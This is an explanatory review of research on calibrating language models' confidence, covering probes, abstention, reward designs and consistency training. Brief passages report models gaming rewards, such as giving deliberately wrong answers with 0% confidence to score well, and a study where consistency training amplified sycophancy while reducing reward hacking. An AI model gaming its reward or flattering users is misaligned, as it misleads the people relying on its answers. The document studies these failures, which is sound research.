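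Replacing an answer changes its wording and length as well as its truth, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-3B with four kinds of replacement. In their example, the question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation and the model has answered "architect":

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components shared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
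| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another form of the correct answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The preference for high ratings fell by about the same amount every time. In these cases the model's confidence depended on whether the answer was its own and hardly at all on whether it was true. Some training methods try to correct this fault.

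The researchers had selected atypical cases, in which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence, so only the similar falls in the other three rows are informative. They also found a group of cases in which the correct answer raised confidence, and its ten most important components did not overlap with those of the first group. In Kim and Kang's broader test, described earlier, models rated their own wrong answers only 4.4 points higher than another model's. The mechanism probably explains one type of overconfident error, and so far researchers have traced it only in small models.

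Weakening the components during the confidence rating greatly reduced calibration error. On a set of questions from Google searches, it fell from 0.551 to 0.103 for Qwen and from 0.507 to 0.088 for Llama. Both models answered about 20% of these questions correctly, so always reporting 20% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.16. The best scores with the intervention were 0.159 for Qwen and 0.199 for Llama. The intervention corrected the general level of confidence but added little information about which answers were right.

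### Confidence and the decision to answer

A signal can influence a model's behavior without being a good predictor of success. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. The model got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token confidence from the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

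To test whether confidence causes the decision, the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where it had little or no such preference, and computed the average difference in activations between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

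This is good evidence that an internal signal influences the choice. It is weaker evidence that the signal estimates success, because the researchers defined the signal by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining. Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Instructions to use a particular threshold also worked imperfectly. When GPT-4o's token confidence was 80% and the instructed threshold was about 46%, it should have answered, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

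A related experiment compares the two things that confidence might predict. In Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, and only afterwards got the chance to withhold the answer. The decision–truth gap is

AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness.

The gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence, over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, and was close to zero for token confidence. The gap for stated confidence was about as large in reasoning models as in the others.

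Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than its correctness even if it is only an estimate of success. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, however noisy they were as estimates. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict, in the four models that answered without extended reasoning. For ratings given as verbal labels, the remainder still predicted decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The remainder could be a separate readiness to commit, or an error in the model's self-evaluation that affects both the rating and the later decision. Either way, the fact that a model acts on its ratings is not independent evidence that they are accurate.

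### Probes before and after solving

Much of this commitment signal seems to arise only after the model has answered. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 from activations just after the answer, but only 0.68 from those at the end of the question. For correctness, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.53.

Kale made a similar comparison for correctness, using five open models and three kinds of question. One probe read the activations before the model answered, and another read them afterwards. A third predictor used only the earlier activations, but its training target was the later probe's estimate instead of a right or wrong mark. Kale calls this method future confidence distillation. The average AUROCs were:

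| Questions | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor has no input that the first probe lacks, so its advantage must come from a better training target. The target is probably better because a graded estimate carries more information about each question than a single mark. Kale reports that the distilled predictor outperformed a probe trained on 25 marks after training on just 25 examples. However, the later probe that supplied the targets had learned from the full training set, so this comparison favors distillation.

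Kale's distilled predictors worked on new question sets within the same domain but much less well across domains, for example from factual recall to mathematics. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, output consistency was the signal that carried over to distant topics. Kale's predictors may therefore rely on a more domain-specific signal, such as which familiar kinds of question the model tends to get right, but this is a guess because Kale did not measure consistency.

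### A diagnostic procedure

The candidate signals agree on most tasks, so the tester can't tell from an overall score which one a self-assessment follows. Telling them apart requires tasks on which they disagree, and output consistency is a good signal to test first.

1. Sample about 100 answers to each question and group them by meaning. Record the success rate and the share of the most common answer, which serves as a simple measure of consistency when there are no fixed options.
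2. Use half of the samples to pick one group of questions that the system consistently gets right and another that it consistently gets wrong. Match the groups on topic, question type and length.
3. Measure success on the other half of the samples, and collect in-advance estimates in separate prompts.
4. Divide the difference between the groups' average self-assessments by the difference between their success rates.

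Consistency and accuracy conflict only when a system is consistent but wrong, because a system whose answers vary widely in meaning can't be right 90% of the time.

The result is near 1 if the self-assessment follows success and near 0 if it follows consistency. Suppose the success rates are 96% and 3%, and the average self-assessments are 86% and 79%. Dividing the 7-point difference in self-assessment by the 93-point difference in success gives about 0.08, so the estimates follow consistency almost entirely. With 100 questions per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 5.5 points. A low result doesn't mean that the estimates are badly calibrated overall, because the tester chose cases in which consistency misleads.

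The same approach works for other signals:

| Signal | Comparison | Result if the estimate follows the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions the system solves and fails within one topic | Equal estimates |
| Question type | Two-choice and open questions with equal success rates | Higher for two-choice questions |
| Familiarity | Famous and obscure subjects with equal success rates | Higher for famous subjects |
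| Committed answer | The system's own wrong answer and another plausible wrong answer | Higher for its own |
| Readiness to commit | Right and wrong answers that the system later stands by | Equal estimates |

For familiarity, the PopQA question set is convenient because it records each subject's popularity on Wikipedia. The last two rows apply only to estimates made after answering.

Changing a single question can provide stronger evidence than comparing different questions. The tester takes a question to which the system gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time and adds a passage containing the correct answer. If the system now gives the correct answer 95% of the time, its success rate has risen from about 2% while its consistency has stayed at 0.82. A self-assessment that follows consistency will hardly move. If the self-assessment rises, it might be reacting to the extra text, so the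 tester should also try a passage on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer.

A regression of the self-assessment on success, consistency and topic is safer as a supplement to the matched groups than on its own. It uses every question, but success and consistency are usually so closely correlated that a few unusual questions can determine the result. Noise in the success rates can also make the regression attribute some of the effect of success to consistency.

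Finally, the tester should repeat the comparison on unfamiliar topics, keeping whole subjects out of any training or tuning of the estimator. A new category label isn't enough, as the arithmetic test showed. Separate results for near and distant questions will reveal an estimator that scores 0.9 close to its training data and 0.1 elsewhere. On distant topics, software should check an answer against a search or a different model even when the estimate is high.

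## Training self-assessment to follow difficulty

To train a self-assessment, a developer must first choose its target, the number each estimate should match. The target for an estimate made in advance is the success rate over many attempts. The target for an estimate made after answering is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

CALIBER, the method from Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to give both estimates in the same reply. During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If 20 attempts succeed, the target for the in-advance estimate is 20/32, or 62.5%, in all 32 attempts. The target for the after-answer estimate is 100% in the 20 successful attempts and 0% in the other 12.

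### Why squared error leads to the true probability

Training that penalizes the squared distance between an estimate b and the outcome y, known as the Brier score, favors b = s, the true success probability. The expected absolute distance is s + (1 − 2s)b, which is instead minimized by an estimate of 100% whenever s is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

With squared error, the best estimate is still s if any other target T that averages s replaces the outcome:

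E[(b − T)²] = (b − s)² + Var(T).

A single right or wrong mark and the success rate over 32 attempts both average s, so training on either leads to the same estimate before answering. The success rate has only 1/32 of the variance, so using a single mark instead makes training noisier. Using the success rate to train an estimate made after answering is a more serious problem, because nothing in training then makes the estimate differ between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

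### Adding confidence to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so an answer gets the same reward whether the model reports 30% or 99% confidence. The reward also favors guessing, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

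Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way, and it then stated a confidence of 90% or more almost every time. Their alternative, RLCR, subtracts the squared error from the reward:

R = y − (b − y)².

| | States 90% | States 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.09 |

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% earns 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27 on average, and stating 30% earns 0.09. If the chance is 90%, stating 90% earns 0.81 and stating 30% earns 0.45. Stating the accurate number earns more in both cases. When b = s, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s², which increases with s, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

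The correctness term is essential because, with squared error alone, a model can score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Replacing squared error with the logarithmic score can cause the same problem even when the reward includes the correctness term. An accurate report earns s + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s), which is negative when s is below about 65%, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. In a simple prediction game with five options, a model trained with this reward almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. On ordinary factual questions it kept answering normally, so the risk depends on the task.

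The factual questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs from each of 20,000 training examples, so difficulty varied a lot among questions of the same kind. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs in place and on six unfamiliar sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

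| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

RLCR had the best calibration and discrimination in this comparison, but its average error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 points. On mathematics, the separate classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), so training one model both to answer questions and to judge its answers isn't always best.

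RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence, but most of the gain came from the reward. Asking for the same analysis from a model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing one. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning process.

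### Training both estimates together

CALIBER's reward for each attempt has four parts:

R = y + F + [1 − (b₁ − p̂)²] + [1 − (b₂ − y)²].

Here F is 1 if the reply has the required format, b₁ is the in-advance estimate, b₂ is the after-answer estimate, and p̂ is the success rate over the 32 attempts.

When all four reward parts were used from the start, the in-advance estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered. The algorithm compares the total rewards of attempts at the same problem, so a part influences training only if it differs between attempts. The target p̂ is the same for all 32 attempts, so if b₁ hardly varies, its reward is nearly constant and the parts that depend on y dominate. Finlay and colleagues therefore added a warm-up stage that rewards only b₁ and the format. It took 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 for a 30-billion-parameter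 one.

On held-out mathematics problems, the smaller model's after-answer estimate had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR under the same conditions. Its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.753 for RLCR, and accuracy was about the same. For the larger model, the two methods had similar ECE and AUROC.

The researchers swapped the targets to test whether the choice matters. On three unfamiliar question sets, the swap raised the after-answer estimate's calibration error (ECE) by 0.03 to 0.23 in both models. Some of the larger model's increase may come from the schedule, because the swapped runs are described as having a warm-up of 400 steps instead of 100. Discrimination worsened less than the theory might suggest, since knowing which questions are hard is often enough to rank answers to different questions. On trivia, a simpler method that trained only an after-answer estimate, with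 the success rate as its target, had a higher AUROC than CALIBER in both models.

The larger model did badly on the in-advance estimate, which is the one that has to follow difficulty. The averages below combine Finlay and colleagues' figures for right and wrong answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | 7B: accuracy, in advance, after answer | 30B: accuracy, in advance, after answer |
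|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78%, 75%, 77% | 82%, 93%, 83% |
| TriviaQA | 63%, 59%, 71% | 57%, 89%, 68% |
| GPQA | 38%, 52%, 43% | 58%, 89%, 59% |
| SimpleQA | 5%, 37%, 35% | 5%, 88%, 45% |

Between mathematics and SimpleQA, the larger model's accuracy fell by 77 points, but its in-advance estimate fell by only about 5. The smaller model's estimate fell by about half as much as its accuracy. The shorter warm-up may be one reason, because the larger model spent 400 steps in the stage where the in-advance reward has little influence. This is a guess, since the two models also differ in size and architecture. A developer who looked only at the larger model's excellent after-answer calibration would miss the failure in its in-advance estimates.

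### Contrasting right and wrong answers

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, aim at sensitivity to the answer. They argue that models are overconfident mainly because their stated confidence barely depends on the answer they gave. To check this, they took pairs of different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible confidence rating. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

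D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap.

In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most divergences were close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two wrong answers should get the same low confidence, and with four options, half of the possible pairs contain two wrong answers. Two further checks support the diagnosis. The models attended less to the answer than to the question when they produced the rating, and the answer's words had little influence on the rating according to a gradient-based measure.

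For training, Seo and colleagues sampled 4,000 trivia questions and kept those that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most likely next token. They paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This left about 1,000 pairs for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral 7B. The loss adds four terms with equal weight, where μ<sub>r</sub> and μ<sub>w</sub> are the average confidence in the right and the wrong answer:

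- The language term is the average of −log P over the tokens of the right answer. It preserves the model's ability to answer questions.
- The divergence term, max(0, 0.6 − D), makes the ratings of the two answers differ, but doesn't determine which should be higher.
- The margin term, max(0, 1 − (μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)), makes the right answer's rating higher.
- The sum term, |1 − (μ<sub>r</sub> + μ<sub>w</sub>)|, makes the two ratings add up to 100%, because exactly one of the answers is right.

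If a model rates the right answer at 80% and the wrong one at 70%, the margin term is 0.9 and the sum term is 0.5. At 90% and 10%, the terms are 0.2 and 0.

This loss doesn't guarantee calibration. The margin term is linear in confidence, like absolute distance, so it favors extreme ratings. The training data also contain only questions the model can answer, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. ADVICE therefore trains sensitivity to the answer directly, and any sensitivity to difficulty is a by-product.

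Calibration nevertheless improved in all three models. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC, before and after training. The training data included neither MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, nor LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 0.10, 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.27 → 0.09, 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.23, 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 → 0.15, 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.29, 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.36, 0.52 → 0.59 |
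| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 → 0.06, 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.21 → 0.06, 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.12, 0.51 → 0.58 |

On LogiQA, ratings still barely separated right from wrong answers, so most of the improvement there came from lower confidence overall.

The divergence term mattered most in Gemma. Adding it to the language term cut ECE on trivia from 0.23 to 0.09, and then adding the sum term lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.13 to 0.08. Llama was better calibrated on trivia when trained with only the language and divergence terms than with the full loss (0.06 against 0.10), so the best combination depends on the model and the questions.

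ADVICE trains with letter grades and the digits 0 to 9, but calibration also improved when the models used percentages, decimals or the words low, medium and high. On trivia, Llama's ECE for percentages fell from 0.19 to 0.05. Seo and colleagues also replaced the answer with blank padding. Among the models they show, the untrained ones remained highly confident and the trained ones gave low ratings, which shows that the trained models' ratings depend on having an answer to assess. A plausible wrong answer would be a harder test, because a model could learn to lower its confidence only when the answer is missing or strange.

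### Supervised methods with other targets

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use squared error without reinforcement learning. The model answers each question once, and the method then reads the probability q<sub>i</sub> that the model gives to each confidence number i, for example from 0 to 100. The loss is

Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>(y − i/100)².

The training loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training needs only one graded answer per question.

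The training questions affect calibration. After training on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.04 on that set and 0.13 on grade-school mathematics. After training on the mathematics instead, it had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.08 on the mathematics. ConfTuner can also train one model to rate a closed model's answers. A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.10 over five question sets, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

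Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, use a different target. They sample 100 answers to each question and record the share of samples that give each answer. They then convert these shares into probabilities by checking against an answer key how often answers with a given share are right. Finally, they train the model to add one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", to its answer.

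This target is a calibrated form of output consistency, so the method can miss errors that the model makes consistently. The method can also reduce accuracy, because the model learns to produce the wrong answers in its training data. In one small model, adding up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses "honesty alignment" to mean training a model to report its chance of success before it answers. Its method, EliCal, greatly reduces the number of marked answers this training needs. EliCal first trains the model to predict how consistent its answers will be across 20 samples, which requires no answer key, and then trains it on success rates for a small set of questions with known answers. The first stage could help the model's estimates generalize,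 but it might also strengthen the tendency Yax and colleagues found for trained estimates to follow consistency on distant topics.

| Method | Training data | Target | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | 2,000 questions, one answer each | Correctness of the answer | Average ECE over five sets from 0.28 to 0.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 20,000 questions, 100 answers each | Calibrated share of matching answers | AUROC on MMLU of 0.74, against 0.55 for asking an untrained model (Llama 3.2 3B) |
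| EliCal | About 560,000 questions without an answer key and 1,000 with one, 20 samples each | Output consistency, then success rate | About 98% of the performance reached with 560,000 marked questions |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, questions and measures. ConfTuner takes the fewest resources to try. EliCal is the only one of the three designed to estimate confidence before answering. Asking a ConfTuner model for its confidence before the answer raised its average ECE from 0.11 to 0.18.

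### Models that start with high confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. They mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

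Let π<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model states value i, u<sub>i</sub> the expected reward for that value, and ū the average reward over all values. The strength with which training pushes the model towards value i is

π<sub>i</sub>(u<sub>i</sub> − ū).

Training therefore gives little push to a value that the model rarely states, however good that value is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. Under squared error, the push towards 30% is 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated both values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.11, which is about 25 times as strong. With 32 replies per question, the model would never state 30% for 72% of such questions.

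When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. From an easier to a harder mathematics benchmark, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The model's confidence habits before training may also explain why Damani and colleagues had less success with it than with Qwen2.5. They lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

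The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own mark (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, right answers get 65% and wrong ones get 15%, so the targets average 30%, matching the success rate. When the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, these targets are too close together, but the later reinforcement learning can widen the gap.

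Most of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solved many problems every time or never. CalibSFT draws equal numbers of replies for each target value so that training covers the whole range. It trains the model's confidence on all replies but its reasoning only on correct ones, to avoid teaching the model its own mistakes.

Starting from CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC, on average, for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With RLCR, it lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight sets of general questions, and raised accuracy by nearly two points on both. But CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

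With RLCR, average confidence also followed accuracy more closely across benchmarks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.96 over eight mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 over the general ones. Even with these correlations, the slope of confidence against accuracy could still be well below 1.

### Which properties the studies tested

All seven methods improved calibration or discrimination, but the main experiments hardly tested the two properties separately:

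| Method | Reworded questions | Unfamiliar question sets | Changed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | No | Six | In the training data only |
| CALIBER | No | Three | Only between question sets |
| ADVICE | No, but new rating formats | Two | No |
| ConfTuner | No, but new rating formats | Four | No |
| Uncertainty Distillation | No | No | No |
| EliCal | No | Five, and MMLU | No |
| CalibSFT | No | Eight | Between question sets, and with different limits on working |

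The tests with new rating formats only partly test invariance, because a model can be well calibrated in two formats and still give the same answer different confidence in each. In the RLCR experiments, the model assessed one fixed answer 16 times, and its confidence mostly varied little. This measures random variation when the confidence question stays the same, not the effect of rewording it.

When a test compares different question sets, a model may only be recognizing the type of question. CalibSFT avoids this problem in a test that keeps the questions the same and varies the limit on the model's working. On a 2026 mathematics contest, CalibSFT gave better calibration than RLCR alone at every limit. At 10,000 tokens, for example, its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.23 for RLCR alone.

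The HotpotQA data allow a more direct test. A developer can present each held-out question with both, one or neither of the paragraphs it needs, and compare how the success rate and the self-assessment change. Removing an irrelevant paragraph of similar length provides a control, as long as the success rate stays the same.

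## Training for invariance without flattening the estimates

Consistency training penalizes a model for giving different outputs to inputs that should get the same one. To apply it to self-assessments, a developer collects several wordings of each task or confidence question and adds a penalty that grows with the spread of the model's estimates across those wordings. This could make the estimates invariant to wording, a property hardly tested in work on the training methods above. But estimates can also become more alike because the model has stopped responding to difficulty.

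Pres and colleagues describe three ways to impose consistency in general. A developer can require it strictly, add a penalty with weight λ to the ordinary training loss, or find the nearest set of consistent outputs and train the model towards them. They recommend keeping a loss based on correct answers or rewards, because a model's outputs can be consistent but useless. Calibration, for example, requires an answer key, because comparing a model's estimates across wordings doesn't show whether they match its success rate.

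### Why a penalty alone fails

Suppose a model gives the estimates b₁, …, b<sub>m</sub> under m wordings of a task, with average b̄. A natural penalty is their variance:

(1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> (b<sub>j</sub> − b̄)².

If the success probability is the same under every wording, the penalty is zero for both a perfect estimator and one that answers 50% to everything.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report this kind of collapse in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, on pairs of paraphrased yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When the loss measured only the difference between the model's answer probabilities for the two paraphrases, the model learned to always answer "Yes", and its accuracy fell to chance.

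Adding an equally weighted term for correct answers prevented the collapse. On 158 test questions, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference well within what chance could produce. On X-rays from another hospital dataset, the share of answers that changed fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. The experiment concerned answers, but training self-assessments for invariance alone has the same trivial solution.

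A consistency penalty can also preserve an error that all wordings share. An estimator that is 30 points too high under every wording is already consistent, so the penalty doesn't correct it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training on models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but amplified sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The outcome depended on which behaviors were already stable under the variations used in training.

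### What the penalty does to correct estimates

Now add the penalty to squared error, which on its own leads to the true success probability. Let s<sub>j</sub> be the success probability under wording j and s̄ the average over the wordings. The loss is

L = (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> (b<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)² + λ(1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> (b<sub>j</sub> − b̄)².

Write d<sub>j</sub> = b<sub>j</sub> − b̄ and e<sub>j</sub> = s<sub>j</sub> − s̄ for the deviations from the averages. Both sets of deviations sum to zero, so the loss splits into

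L = (b̄ − s̄)² + (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> [(d<sub>j</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>)² + λd<sub>j</sub>²].

The first part is smallest when b̄ = s̄. The second is smallest when d<sub>j</sub> = e<sub>j</sub>/(1 + λ). The best estimate is therefore

b<sub>j</sub> = s̄ + (s<sub>j</sub> − s̄)/(1 + λ).

If the success probability is the same under every wording, this equals s for any λ, and the penalty does no harm. If it differs, the penalty pulls the estimates together. For a task with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 under two wordings, the results are:

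| λ | Estimate for the first wording | Estimate for the second wording | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.032 |
| Strict consistency | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.040 |

With λ = 1, software that attempts every task rated above 45% will now attempt the task under the second wording, where attempts fail six times in ten. The average over the two wordings is still correct, so a test that pools them will not reveal the problem.

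A developer who has measured the success rates can avoid this distortion by penalizing the variance of the errors, b<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>, instead of the variance of the estimates. With this penalty, the loss is smallest at b<sub>j</sub> = s<sub>j</sub> for every λ, so training pushes the estimates to change by the same amount as the success rates, and to stay constant when the success rates do.

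Even with equal success probabilities, a penalty can flatten the estimates if the model has limited information. The derivation assumes that the model can set each estimate freely. Suppose instead that all it has is a cue equal to the success probability plus an error that changes with the wording. Let S be the variance of success probabilities between tasks and N the variance of the error. The best straight-line estimate then has a slope on the success probability of

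S / [S + (1 + λ)N].

With S = 0.08 and N = 0.02, the slope is 0.80 without a penalty, 0.67 with λ = 1 and 0.29 with λ = 9. The estimator without a penalty is calibrated and makes the best use of its cue. The estimator with λ = 9 is far too flat, since success changes by 2.8 points for each point of confidence. If the cue were question length, for example, a strong penalty would make the model ignore length without giving it a better cue.

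### Choosing the training pairs

The penalty is safest when the confidence question is reworded and asked separately from the attempts, because the correct estimate is then the same for every wording. For estimates made after answering, the developer can also vary the form of a fixed answer, for example by giving a person's full name in one version and only the surname in another. Matta and colleagues treat equal confidence for equivalent questions and equal confidence for equivalent answers as separate requirements.

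If two wordings of a task have passed an equivalence test, the developer can penalize differences between the system's estimates for them. If they have failed, the developer should train each estimate toward the measured success rate for its own wording and leave out the penalty.

Many pairs will fall in between, because the success rates are too noisy to decide. A moderate penalty can then help, since a model that fits every measured rate exactly also fits the noise. Let V be the variance of the true success probabilities across wordings and E the sampling variance of each measured rate. The best factor by which to shrink the measured deviations is V/(V + E). Setting this equal to 1/(1 + λ) gives

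λ = E/V.

For a success probability near 0.6 and ten attempts per wording, E is 0.024. λ should then be about 10 if the true probabilities typically vary by 5 points across wordings, and 0.6 if they vary by 20 points. The developer can estimate V as half the corrected mean squared difference between wordings, pooled over many tasks. These values of λ are rough upper limits, because a model that learns general patterns from many tasks already averages out some of the noise.

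Pairs also need retesting whenever the model changes. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each. Among problems that a model solved under at least one paraphrase, the share it failed to solve under all three was:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 3% |
| DSMath-7B | 77% | 56% |

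Some paraphrases that were at first unsuitable for the penalty may therefore become suitable for the Qwen models, while many remain unsuitable for DSMath. But solving each paraphrase at least once is too weak a test of equivalence, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time.

The training data should also include pairs of problems that do differ in difficulty, such as a problem with and without a necessary fact, so that training penalizes a constant estimate. Training without low targets doesn't teach a model to report low confidence, as Cacioli (2026) found with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and used the number of correct ones to set a confidence target between 5% and 95%. Under the original plan, Cacioli kept only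 the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. Training on them lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509.

Putting the other 893 questions back raised AUROC to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the gain came from matching targets to questions. But the trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence, and the success rates in those two groups were 22% and 77%, so it was about 17 points off in both. About 85% of the questions had been solved either every time or never, which left few examples of intermediate difficulty. This exploratory result from one small model is a reason to include tasks with success rates throughout the range.

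### An earlier trade-off in image classifiers

Researchers met a similar problem when they trained image classifiers to ignore small changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguished two kinds of error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A classifier that is too sensitive changes its label after a change that doesn't matter, while one that is too invariant keeps its label even when the image has become something else.

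One experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. An automated method made such changes, and 40 people labeled the results. When changing a few dozen pixels made people read an image as a different digit, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 80% of the time. Five classifiers built to resist small changes gave it only 27% to 58% of the time, although some had been designed for other kinds of change. All six classified 99% of the unmodified images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

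One classifier came with a proof that it would keep at least 87% accuracy under any change to an image up to a certain size. The researchers edited 50 images by hand within this limit, and the classifier agreed with people on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but its measure of accuracy used the original digit as the right answer even when the edit had turned that digit into a different one.

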